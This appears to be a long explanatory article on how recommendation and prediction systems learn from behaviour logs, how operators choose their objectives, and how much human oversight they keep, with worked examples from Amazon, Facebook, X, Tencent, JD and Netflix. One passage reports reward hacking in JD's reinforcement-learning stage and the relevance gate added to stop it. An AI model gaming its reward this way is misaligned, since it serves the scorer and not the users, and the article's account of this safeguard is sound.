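# Recommendation and Prediction Systems That Run With Little Human Supervision: How They Learn, Act and Are Overseen

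## What these systems do, and two meanings of "unsupervised"

Recommendation and prediction systems are computer programs that infer what people want, or what state they are in, from records of what they do and write, and then act on the inference. Online shops use them to choose which products to show. Social platforms use them to order posts and videos, and some also use them to find users who may be close to suicide. The systems handle far too many cases for a person to look at each one, but how much people still decide varies a good deal between systems. Many readers would call a system that runs without people "unsupervised", but the word also has a different technical meaning.

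Suppose a customer has bought a tent and a sleeping bag from an online shop, and on her next visit the shop shows her a camping lantern. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* describes a method in which the program looks up a list of related items for each of her recent purchases and recommends the items that appear on several lists. Item B counts as related to item A if buyers of A are more likely to buy B than the average customer is. If 2 percent of all customers buy a lantern but 12 percent of tent buyers do, the ten-point gap makes the lantern a strong candidate. Bin bags are a weak candidate even though 41 percent of tent buyers buy them, because 40 percent of all customers do too. No employee checks the suggestion before the customer sees it, and she ignores it if it is a poor one.

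Suppose a man writes a Facebook post late on a Sunday night that sounds like a farewell. A program scores the post on its wording, the comments beneath it, and the time and day it was posted (Facebook, 2018). If the score is high enough, a trained reviewer judges whether the man may be at risk. If so, Facebook shows him ways to get support. In serious cases, it may contact the local authorities, who can carry out a wellness check, in which police or another emergency service visit someone who may be in danger (Card, 2018, *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*). Mistakes in this process can send police to the home of someone who was joking or leave someone in danger without help.

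Such visits are no longer rare. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports that the company's own detection led to over 100 wellness checks in one month. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year. The later figure does not separate posts that software found from posts that users reported, so the two figures do not show how much the software's work has grown.

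### The basic terms

The shop's program is a recommender, a system that picks and orders the items a person sees. Facebook's program is a classifier, a system that sorts cases into classes, here "possibly suicidal" and everything else. Most classifiers do this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

A recommender learns from a behavioural log, the stored record of what users viewed, clicked, bought, skipped or searched for. The operator takes some of this behaviour, such as a like, a click or the time spent on a video, as a sign of interest, called an engagement signal. An explicit preference is something the user states directly, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested". *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports that most platforms collect purchases, viewing time and searches rather than ratings, so the usual task is to predict clicks or a similar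 measure of value.

A modern recommender compares users with items by turning both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar users or items lie close together. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed computes one embedding from a user's features and past engagement and another for each post, then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. With only two numbers per list, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.74, while the same user and a post at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18. The first post goes forward as a candidate. Real embeddings are much longer, and even the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers.

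The objective is the quantity that a system is trained or tuned to maximise. For each candidate post, X's model estimates the probability of 15 actions, among them a like, a reply, a block and a report, and the feed ranks posts mainly by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. X's January release left out the weights' values, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that examined it, so outsiders can see the form of the objective but not how many likes offset one block.

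An objective is also narrower than a purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, treats objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as the use its provider meant it for. Facebook's classifier scores posts by their similarity to earlier posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, but its purpose is to get help to people in time. It could do the scoring well and still fail at that purpose, for instance if people in danger stopped writing the way they used to.

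### Learning without labels, running without people

In machine learning, "unsupervised" describes the training data. The European Commission sets out the usual distinction between supervised learning, where the training examples are labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, where they are not. In supervised learning, people might label e-mails as "spam" or "not spam", and the program learns which features go with each label. In unsupervised learning, a pharmaceutical company might use a program to group chemical compounds by similarity without telling it what the groups should be. In self-supervised learning, which the Commission counts as a branch of unsupervised learning, the data themselves provide the answers. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a sentence, and the text already contains that word. A recommender can learn from a shopping history in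 the same way, by predicting the last purchase from the earlier ones, checking its prediction against the actual purchase and adjusting.

In everyday speech, "unsupervised" means that nobody is watching. The technical literature and the law mostly call this autonomy. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it, and adds that people can supervise at any stage, from design to daily operation. The Commission defines autonomy by how a system interacts with its surroundings, whatever technique it uses. Here, autonomy means how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step.

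Every combination of the two meanings is possible.

| | The system acts alone in each case | A person approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| **People labelled the training data** | Spam filter | Facebook's detector of suicidal posts |
| **Nobody labelled the data by hand** | Shop recommender, social feed | Program that groups compounds, from which chemists choose some to test |

The opening cases differ in both senses of "unsupervised". Feeds and shops learn largely from logs of what users do, and no one checks the individual results. Facebook's classifier learned from posts that friends and family had reported and from the decisions of trained reviewers, and it sends its findings to reviewers. But a system that learns from human labels can also run without human review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language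 models took over roughly half of the moderation requests that people at Meta used to handle, and that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. The report is about content moderation in general and does not mention suicide detection.

The line between labelled and unlabelled data is less firm than it looks in the table, because a click can also serve as a label. *Contrastive Self-supervised Learning in Recommender Systems* (Jing, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses "labeled data" as another name for interactions between users and items. The model in *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) can combine self-supervised and supervised learning on one log. Its first task is to predict the next item in a user's history, which is self-supervised. A second, optional task is to predict what the user did with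 the item, with the recorded click or long view as the correct answer. This is supervised learning, except that nobody is hired to label the data. Training reduces the sum of the two errors.

To judge such a system, it is more useful to ask who supplied the answers and what question they were answering. A company can pay strangers to label photographs, but *Self-Supervised Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that personalised recommendation depends on data that users themselves generate. A Facebook reviewer answered the question of whether the writer of a post was at risk. When a person clicks on a video without being asked anything, the operator has to interpret the click, and takes it as a sign of interest. If that interpretation is wrong, the recommender learns the wrong thing even though the log is accurate.

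### Four decisions that describe autonomy

People can closely manage some aspects of a system and leave others alone. A person can decide what the system learns from, what it maximises, what it does in a single case, and when its model changes, or leave any of these four decisions to the system.

In both opening cases, people chose what the systems would learn from, but they left different amounts for the systems to work out. Amazon's researchers chose purchase histories, and customers' purchases have supplied the data ever since. X has left more of the details to its model. It writes that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning every measurement an engineer had chosen as relevant, and that the model now learns what is relevant from the engagement history. Facebook's team chose more of the inputs itself. It began with keywords from experts, found that people use the same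 words in jokes, and moved to learning from reports and reviewers' decisions. It then added the time of day and the day of the week because research had linked both to crises.

People also choose what a system maximises, at least at the start. The OECD holds that a system's objectives always originate with a person who began its development, although it concedes that engineers may not know which objectives their training data imply. The choice of objective can greatly affect how well a system performs. Amazon Science describes a team that set out in 2014 to improve film recommendations and trained a neural network to work out which films each customer was likely to watch, regardless of when. The network did worse than a list of the fortnight's most popular rentals. The team then trained the same type of network to predict what customers would watch in the next two weeks, and it beat Amazon's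 established method two to one, measured by whether the customer watched at least one of the top six suggestions. Facebook's engineers combined several classifiers to maximise recall, the share of genuine cases that the system catches, while trying to keep false alarms from overwhelming the reviewers.

The opening cases differ most in who or what chooses the action in a single case. At the shop the recommender chooses, because the program alone determines which product fills the space on the page and which ones the customer never sees. This counts as a decision under the European Commission's rule of thumb that a recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically. The customer still chooses whether to buy, so *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes even the most advanced recommenders as keeping a human in the loop at the point of consumption.

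At Facebook, a reviewer decides what to do about a post that the classifier scores highly, but a post with a low score never reaches a reviewer unless another user reports it. Human review therefore catches false alarms but not misses, and Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that its classifier did not find every post that expressed suicidal thoughts. Meta's *Suicide prevention* still describes this arrangement, with a member of staff reviewing each report, whether it came from a user or from the software. Meta has applied the same rule to its newer alerts for parents whose teenagers discuss suicide with its chatbot, but it describes the manual check as applying while it is still improving the detection, which leaves open what happens afterwards.

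The last decision, when to change the model, covers both routine refreshes and changes of method. Amazon found early on that it could recompute its lists of related items every day, and a refresh of that sort needs no one's judgement. People still decide when to change the method. Amazon's original formula made products look more closely related than they were, because people who buy any given product tend to buy a lot of everything. The lists kept refreshing with this flaw until researchers corrected the formula, several years after publishing the original. At Facebook, engineers added a neural network to the first version of the classifier, which had worked by counting chunks of text.

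Frequent automatic changes make it harder to give assurances about a system. The OECD warns that the assurances an operator gave at launch can become invalid as the system adapts. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says it compares a new moderation model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys the model only when it consistently does better than current methods, and monitors it from then on. An employee in The Decoder's report complained that the rollout had too little oversight for its speed.

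### From collaborative filtering to sequence models

Researchers built the first recommenders in the 1990s. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) names two early approaches, content-based filtering, which suggests items similar to those a user already liked, and collaborative filtering, which draws on the behaviour of other users. Amazon was running its item-to-item version of collaborative filtering by about 1997, six years before its researchers published the method. Matrix factorisation followed, which places users and items in one shared space of embeddings. It quickly became dominant, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. According to *CARA* (2026), recommenders then began to take the order of events into account. In 2016, GRU4Rec processed a user's history one item at a time with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary forward from step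 to step. By 2018 researchers were using self-attention, which lets a model weigh any earlier item directly, however long ago it came. In 2024, HSTU treated large-scale recommendation as turning one sequence into another. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) credits that work with the first demonstration in a large industrial setting that bigger models recommend better, just as bigger language models perform better. Recommenders and language models now share methods. For example, the model that ranks posts on X is adapted from Grok-1, a language model built to produce text.

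## How a recommender learns from behaviour

A large platform has too many items to examine them all for each visitor, so operators narrow the choice in stages. Fast methods discard most of the catalogue, and slower, more accurate ones sort what is left. *TGR* (2026), a report on the recommenders behind the news, video, music and web-novel services of the Chinese company Tencent, describes catalogues of tens to hundreds of millions of items and a limit of tens of milliseconds for each stage.

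### From the log to the page and back

Learning starts with the behavioural log. The log should include the products a customer in the camping shop saw and ignored, as well as those she clicked or bought, because five purchases from ten showings suggest much stronger interest than five from a thousand.

The operator then turns the log into descriptions of users and items that a program can compare. Each description can be as simple as a list of a product's buyers, or an embedding that a model has learned.

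In the retrieval stage, quick methods use these descriptions to pick candidates. Large operators often run several at once. The music app described in *Gryphon* (2026) had more than 15 candidate generators, which together supplied 10,000 tracks per request. A light scoring model, the preranker, cut these to 3,000.

The ranking stage scores the remaining candidates with a larger model that can use more information about the user, the item and the moment. X's feed combines the 15 predicted actions into one score at this stage, using weights that someone has to choose.

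A ranker that scores items one by one may put three nearly identical lanterns at the top, since each scores highly on its own. A last stage, reranking, adjusts the list as a whole and can spread similar items out. Filters around this stage handle duplicates, safety and business rules. Few candidates get through all these steps. On one Tencent platform, only about one in a hundred candidates from even the better retrieval methods reached a user's screen.

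The operator logs what the user does with the finished page and retrains the models on those logs. Tencent retrains one of its more computationally demanding models weekly and uses it to refresh stored predictions daily. The ranker in *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) takes in new data every day. After the first round, the logs also reflect the recommender's earlier choices, which can distort what it learns next.

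### Finding products that go together

Item-to-item filtering, the method behind Amazon's related products, needs only the lists of buyers. Take four shoppers and three products, with a 1 for each purchase:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tent** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Stove** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Novel** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A common measure of how well two rows match is cosine similarity. For ones and zeros it comes to

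$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i \, n_j}}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of people who bought each product and $n_{ij}$ is the number who bought both. Three shoppers bought the tent, two bought the stove, and two bought both, so the similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. The tent and the novel have only shopper C in common, which gives 1/√6, or 0.41. The shop therefore shows the next tent buyer the stove.

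The division keeps bestsellers from scoring as similar to everything. If another thousand people bought the novel but not the tent, its similarity to the tent would fall from 0.41 to about 0.02, although C still owns both. Amazon instead corrects for popularity by comparing tent buyers with the average customer.

The shop could instead look for people whose histories resemble the new customer's and recommend what they bought. But it would then have to search a huge and changing set of customers, whereas it can work out the product lists in advance. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Amazon cut the data space it needed by a factor of up to a thousand when it switched to comparing items.

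Counting shared buyers doesn't help the shop relate products that have none. Nobody in the table bought both the stove and the novel, so their similarity is zero, even though the tent links them through C. In a catalogue of millions, most pairs of products have no shared buyers.

### Placing users and items on one map

Matrix factorisation gets round the gaps by giving every user and every item an embedding of the same length, often 20 to 100 numbers. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, predict a rating as the dot product of the two embeddings:

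$$\hat{r}_{ui} = q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Here $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$, $q_i$ is the item's embedding and $p_u$ is the user's. X's feed uses the same calculation, a dot product, to match users with posts. Each position in $q_i$ measures how much of some property the item has, and the same position in $p_u$ measures how much the user likes that property. Nobody names the properties beforehand. When the three researchers plotted films from Netflix ratings, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads.

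Training looks for the embeddings that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i) \in \mathcal{K}} (r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u)^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert q_i \rVert^2 + \lVert p_u \rVert^2 \right)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of user–item pairs with a known rating and $r_{ui}$ is the actual rating. The squared term is the prediction error. The other term penalises large numbers, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without it, the model could fit the few known ratings almost perfectly and predict new ones badly. The sum skips films that a user never rated, so a blank does not count as a dislike.

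One popular training method goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts the user's and item's embeddings slightly to reduce the error. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 0.5 for the item and 0.8 for the user, so the prediction is 0.4. If the true value is 1, the error is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, the item's number rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, to 0.548, and the user's by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, to 0.83. The new prediction is 0.45. Each rating changes embeddings that are also used in many other predictions, so two items can end up with similar embeddings even if no customer has rated both.

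Some differences in ratings have nothing to do with how well a film matches a user's taste. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less. The model should therefore start from 3.9 stars for Joe's rating of *Titanic* and use the embeddings only to explain how his actual rating differs from that.

Clicks and purchases need different handling from ratings, because they show only that something happened. The system records a crude guess, "probably likes the product" or "probably not interested", and how confident it is in that guess. Confidence is higher for a viewer who returns to a show every week than for one who played it once. Neither ratings nor clicks help with a new product or customer, because neither has any history. The usual remedy for this "cold-start problem" is to use other information,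 such as a description of the product.

### Predicting the next item

The basic form of matrix factorisation ignores the order of events. Someone who bought a pram five years ago and a tent yesterday gets the same embedding as someone who did it the other way round. Next-item prediction keeps the order. The model reads a user's history $h$, turns it into an embedding $e_h$, and learns to give a high probability to the item that came next. Fan and colleagues compute the probability and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

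$$P(i^+ \mid h) = \frac{\exp(e_h \cdot e_{+} / \tau)}{\exp(e_h \cdot e_{+} / \tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(e_h \cdot e_k / \tau)}, \qquad L = -\log P(i^+ \mid h)$$

The item that actually came next is $i^+$, with embedding $e_+$. The embeddings $e_1$ to $e_K$ belong to $K$ other items, called negatives, which the program samples for comparison because scoring the whole catalogue each time would take too long. The dot stands for the dot product, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Lowering it makes small differences in scores count more.

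The user from the first section scored 0.74 with one post and 0.18 with another. If these are the only two options and $\tau$ is 1, the model gives the first post a probability of 0.64 and the second 0.36. The loss is 0.45 if the user opens the first post and 1.01 if the user opens the second, in which case training makes a larger correction.

Self-attention compares each event in a history with the others, so doubling the history's length roughly quadruples the computation for that step. When Fan and colleagues lengthened histories from 64 items to 2,048 on a short-video dataset, the time to process a batch rose from 0.21 to 11.1 milliseconds. They then kept up to 512 recent items in full and condensed older ones into at most eight summaries, one per category. This gave equal or slightly better accuracy in about a sixth of the time.

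### Why a recommender has to try things out

All of these methods learn from responses, and users can respond only to what they see. If a platform shows ten people a new video that one viewer in ten would click on, the chance that none of them clicks is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A recommender that ranks strictly by past clicks would then stop showing the video, so no new evidence could correct the mistake.

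Engineers call the remedy exploration. The system shows some items whose value is still uncertain to learn about them. As a result, some users get a worse item than the system could have offered.

Tencent seems to have run into this problem with BARGE, a model it added to its retrieval stage. BARGE suggested many items that rarely appeared in the logs. According to *TGR*, the later stages may have scored these items too low during the trial, when BARGE served 6 percent of traffic. After the full launch, more responses to such items entered the training data, and BARGE's gains grew, measured against a group of users kept without it. *TGR* offers this only as a plausible explanation and notes that a longer measurement is also less noisy.

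An operator can reserve places for new items among the candidates for recommendation. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes the short-video app Kwai in Brazil, where engineers set a quota for each of several sources of candidates, including one for new items. In a seven-day test, the measure for new items rose by 2.09 percent and usage time by 0.37 percent. The test also added sources aimed at watch time and sharing, so it does not isolate the effect of the quota for new items. The ranker can still drop a new item from the candidates, so the quota does not guarantee that users will see it.

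### Treating a history as a sentence

A language model picks the next word from a fixed vocabulary. A catalogue of a hundred million products, with new ones added every day, is unwieldy as a vocabulary. Many recent systems therefore represent each item as a short series of codes, called a semantic ID, and generate the codes one at a time, as a language model generates words. These systems are a leading kind of generative recommender.

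*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version, describes how to make the codes. A text model turns a product's title and description into a long list of numbers. The program finds the closest match among 256 reference lists, subtracts it, finds the closest match for the remainder in a second set of 256, and then does the same with a third. Each match gives one code, which refines the one before, as each digit refines a number. Three codes give 256³ combinations, about 16.8 million. Kong and colleagues consider this enough for catalogues of hundreds of millions of products, but at that size many products would have to share an ID.

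When a recommender generates an item's ID one code at a time, a mistake in an early code tends to make the later ones wrong too. In a test on beauty products reported in *TGR*, an earlier model got the third code right 77 percent of the time when the codes before it were right, and 0.6 percent of the time when they were not. Many systems therefore keep several partial IDs at each step and choose among them at the end.

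### More than one right answer

The next item is a less clear-cut target than the next word. JD, a Chinese online retailer, sends recommendations to its app a page at a time, and a customer may click on a kettle and buy a lamp from the same page. The same history then appears in the training data with two different answers. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, train JD's model to write out the page instead, starting with the products the customer ordered, then those she clicked, then those she only saw. The loss is the next-item loss added up over every code on the page:

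$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid S_u, y_{<t})$$

where $S_u$ is the user's history written as codes, $y_t$ is the code at position $t$ on the page, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the codes before it.

The data covered about 560 million sequences of behaviour from one month, and the team kept the last day for testing. On that day, GenRec's first ten suggestions included the right product in 45 percent of cases, against 37 percent for a comparable model that learned from one item at a time.

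A service can save computing time by storing its predictions for later use, but by then the viewer may already have watched the predicted title. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) studied this problem at Netflix in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right title comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. For short-term viewing, accuracy fell by 31 percent when predictions were a day old and by 41 percent when they were two days old.

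Xu and colleagues responded by training the model on several of the titles a viewer went on to watch, halving a title's weight for each hour that passed before it was watched. With predictions stored for up to two days, accuracy rose by 22 to 28 percent on all three kinds of task tested. With fresh predictions, accuracy rose for long-term taste but fell for the other two, where training on only the next choice still worked better.

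### Rewarding the model's own suggestions

Training on the log teaches a model to imitate what customers did with the products they happened to see. JD adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which its model, GenRec, produces a group of its own suggestions for one user. Real clicks are too rare to serve as the reward, so a separate model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the user would like each suggestion. Training then makes GenRec more likely to produce the suggestions that scored well compared with the rest of the group.

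This arrangement is open to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. GenRec could produce valid product codes that the scoring model rated highly but that were irrelevant to the user. JD's engineers therefore built a gate that sets the reward to zero when a suggestion falls below a relevance threshold. They also give any product that the customer clicked or bought the highest reward in its group, and add a term to the loss that keeps the model close to actual behaviour.

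With the full method, including the gate, the right product was among the first 50 suggestions in 74 percent of cases, up from 72 percent before reinforcement learning. Without the gate, reinforcement learning lowered the figure to 70 percent. Even with the gate, the reward is still an estimate of a customer's interest, which is narrower than her satisfaction.

### What the new models have replaced

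Tencent is replacing its old pipeline piece by piece. Its new ranker, CCFormer, drops many of the hand-built modules that combined information about users and items. It processes the user's details and history and the candidate items as tokens, and learns which combinations matter. CCFormer needs 20 times as much computation per example as the old ranker, but it processes the history once for all the candidates, and Tencent could handle 30 percent more requests at peak times on the same hardware.

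BARGE generates 50 semantic IDs per request and fetches ten similar items for each. These candidates then go through the old ranking and filtering stages. A third model, HiGR, produces a whole list by first planning what should go in each position and then filling in the codes. Its training contrasts good lists with ones that are badly ordered, unwelcome or repetitive.

Tencent also runs a larger model in the background that stores each user's likely interests as hints for the live generator. In a live test, the share of showings to new users that led to a conversion rose by 13.09 percent. *TGR* describes the whole system as "a stack of coupled models, not yet one model", and the filters for safety, duplicates and business rules remain in place.

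Other companies have simplified their pipelines further. *Gryphon* replaced all the music app's candidate generators and the preranker with one model, which sends 1,000 tracks to the final ranker. In shop search, *OneRetrieval* (2026) reports that one generative model could replace nearly all the retrieval methods without a significant loss of sales conversions. Kwai has simplified its pipeline less. Generated candidates make up 57 percent of what its users in Brazil see, and they still pass through separate ranking stages.

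| System | What the model took over | What engineers still set | Main changes in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GenRec** (JD) | Finding products for the homepage feed | Order of actions on the training page, scoring model, gate | Clicks +9.5%, transactions +8.7% |
| **CCFormer** (Tencent) | Ranking | Actions to predict, filters, business rules | Click rate +3.57% on a video service |
| **BARGE** (Tencent) | One source of candidates | Number of candidates, filters, business rules | Click rate +0.60%, reading time +1.70% |
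| **HiGR** (Tencent) | Retrieval, in some uses also ranking | Three aims for the list and their weights, filters | Watch time +1.22% on one service |
| **Gryphon** (music app) | Over 15 candidate generators and the preranker | Number of candidates passed on; the final ranker stays separate | No significant change in listening time |

### How much the gains tell

All of these figures come from the companies' own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without access to the private traffic. The percentages are also hard to compare, because each depends on the system that the new model replaced. For example, *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test of a new generative model on the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The model raised the value of sales by 25.3 percent over a traditional recommender, but by 3.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval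 0.8 to 6.1) over the site's existing generative model.

Tencent's gain was also larger where its new model, CCFormer, replaced an older kind of ranker. The click rate rose by 3.57 percent there, and by 1 to 2 percent on two services where CCFormer replaced HSTU, which is also a sequence model. JD compared GenRec with its "existing pipeline", so part of the 9.5 percent gain may reflect how dated that pipeline was.

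Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a Netflix model, one with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), not counting its first and last layers, and one with two million. In a week-long test covering a million users, the larger model predicted viewing 7 to 23 percent more accurately, depending on the task, and 28 percent more accurately for new titles, which it judges partly by descriptions and human annotations. The test did not affect what users saw, so it cannot show whether people would watch more if Netflix used the larger model. The team mentions successful live tests but gives no figures. The larger model also had a different training target and handled new titles differently, so the gains cannot be attributed to size alone.

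Size helps some tasks more than others. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve with a ceiling to each task:

$$P(N) = P_0 - \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-a}$$

where $P(N)$ is the accuracy of a model with $N$ parameters, $P_0$ is the ceiling, and $N_0$ and $a$ determine how fast the curve approaches it. Short-term viewing was already close to its ceiling of 0.604. Long-term taste had a much lower ceiling, 0.311, but more room left below it. At JD, a model with 3 billion parameters put the right product in its first ten suggestions in 45 percent of cases, against 41 percent for one with 1.5 billion, and going up to 7 billion added almost nothing.

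These limits matter because an operator has to pay for training repeatedly. Netflix's model learns from 2 trillion recorded events in each training cycle, about as much data as a large language model uses, and then has to be updated as tastes and the catalogue change. Its engineers test ideas on small models before choosing which to use in a full training run.

Software is starting to do some of that experimenting as well. In *AgentX* (2026), AI agents explore combinations of components for a company's ranking model. The combinations that did best on public data also did best on the company's own data, but some of the others ranked differently, so each promising design still needs a test on real traffic data before anyone relies on it.

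## Choosing what the recommender should maximise

A ranking model may predict that a user will probably like one post and probably reply to another. Which post X's feed puts first also depends on the weights its ranking score gives to likes and replies. The model learns to make the predictions from a log of user behaviour, but people set the weights, even at X, where the model learns almost everything else. The log cannot supply the weights because it records how often users reply to posts and how often they block someone, but not how many replies should make up for a block.

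Suppose a video app predicts how long a user will watch each video and how likely she is to tap "not interested". For video A the predictions are 40 seconds and 10 percent. For video B they are 25 seconds and 1 percent. The app ranks videos by

$$\text{score} = \text{seconds} - \lambda \, P(\text{not interested})$$

| λ | Video A | Video B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 40 − 10 = 30 | 25 − 1 = 24 | A |
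| **167** | 40 − 16.7 = 23.3 | 25 − 1.7 = 23.3 | Tie |
| **200** | 40 − 20 = 20 | 25 − 2 = 23 | B |

An operator who sets the weight λ at 100 accepts one more "not interested" tap whenever it brings more than 100 seconds of extra viewing. The operator could try several values on live traffic and keep the best one, but someone would still have to choose how to compare them. If the team compares them by viewing time, a low λ will tend to win.

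### The weights X has disclosed

X published its ranking weights on 13 August 2026, after leaving them out of its January release. Antipov (2026) lists the values in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The company, then still called Twitter, had also disclosed a set in April 2023, which PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces.

| Predicted response | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
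| **Like** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Repost** | 1 | 1 |
| **Reply** | 13.5 | 5 |
| **Reply that the post's author then engages with** | 75 | not listed |
| **Sharing the post by copying its link** | not listed | 20 |
| **"Not interested"** | −74 (negative feedback generally) | −43.2 |
| **Report** | −369 | −234 |

These figures are from one point in time. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its file once. That may be why NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* gives a reply the same weight as 27 reposts, twice the figure in the table.

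Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will respond to a post in a certain way, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. After the August release, people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post, that adds 0.025 to its score, while a report with a thousandth of that probability subtracts about 0.012. But if the viewer has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the post, that subtracts 0.234, and offsetting it would take a 47 percent chance of a like.

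A large weight can therefore mean that the operator values a response highly, or only that the response is rare. Outsiders need to know how common each response is before they can infer the operator's priorities.

X gives viewing time a weight of 0.004 per second, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI. Taken at face value, X's weights mean that one "not interested" tap cancels out 10,800 seconds (three hours) of viewing, compared with 167 seconds at the point where the two videos tie. The comparison is rough because, as JOPR warns, the effect on real rankings also depends on how the system scales its predictions.

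People at X also chose how to adjust scores after the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent, with a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent. X also raised the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. This raises a post's score a lot if the user is likely to reply and hardly at all otherwise.

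The release omits the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X says it withheld them because spammers could use the information. Even a complete list of weights would not show whether the behaviour they reward is a good guide to what users want.

### What people do and what they want

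Operators have good reasons to rely on engagement signals. Every user produces them on every visit, within seconds, whereas surveys reach few people and many users never press a "not interested" button. Engagement signals are also hard to misreport, because the system records that a user watches football even if the user claims to love documentaries.

Behaviour reflects impulse as well as judgement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, thinking that the guest must love them. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. The host's guess would more likely have been right if the bowl had held salad.

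Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. System 2 thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever an item doesn't appeal to system 1. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones.

Let $q$ be the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more, and $p$ the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The user then wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once she has had enough, impulse carries her through another $p/(1-p)$ items before she gets a chance to leave. If a wanted item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, and every item costs her $W$ because she could be doing something else, then

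$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{\bar{v}}{1-q} - W\left(\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Some invented numbers, with $\bar{v}$ at 1.5 and $W$ at 1, show what can go wrong:

| | Items she wants | Items on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original feed** | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| **Feed that stays worthwhile for longer** | 13 | 1 | 14 | +5.5 |
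| **Feed that is harder to put down** | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| **Feed that is harder still to put down** | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from 11 items to 14. They would score the same in a trial that measured only session length, although one leaves the user better off than before and the other worse off. With the last feed, her system 2 foresees a loss, so she stops opening the app. An operator who kept making the feed harder to put down would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

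In this model the platform's only motive is to please its users, so all the harm comes from misreading them. Measuring how often this happens on real platforms takes empirical evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) cites a Mozilla project which found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the videos people later regretted watching.

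A related argument starts from the distinction that the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin drew between what people want and what they want to want. A man may want to watch another clip and also wish that he did not want to. If he watches it anyway, the log does not record this second-order desire. A feed that always has the next clip ready also gives him little chance to consider which desire he would like to act on.

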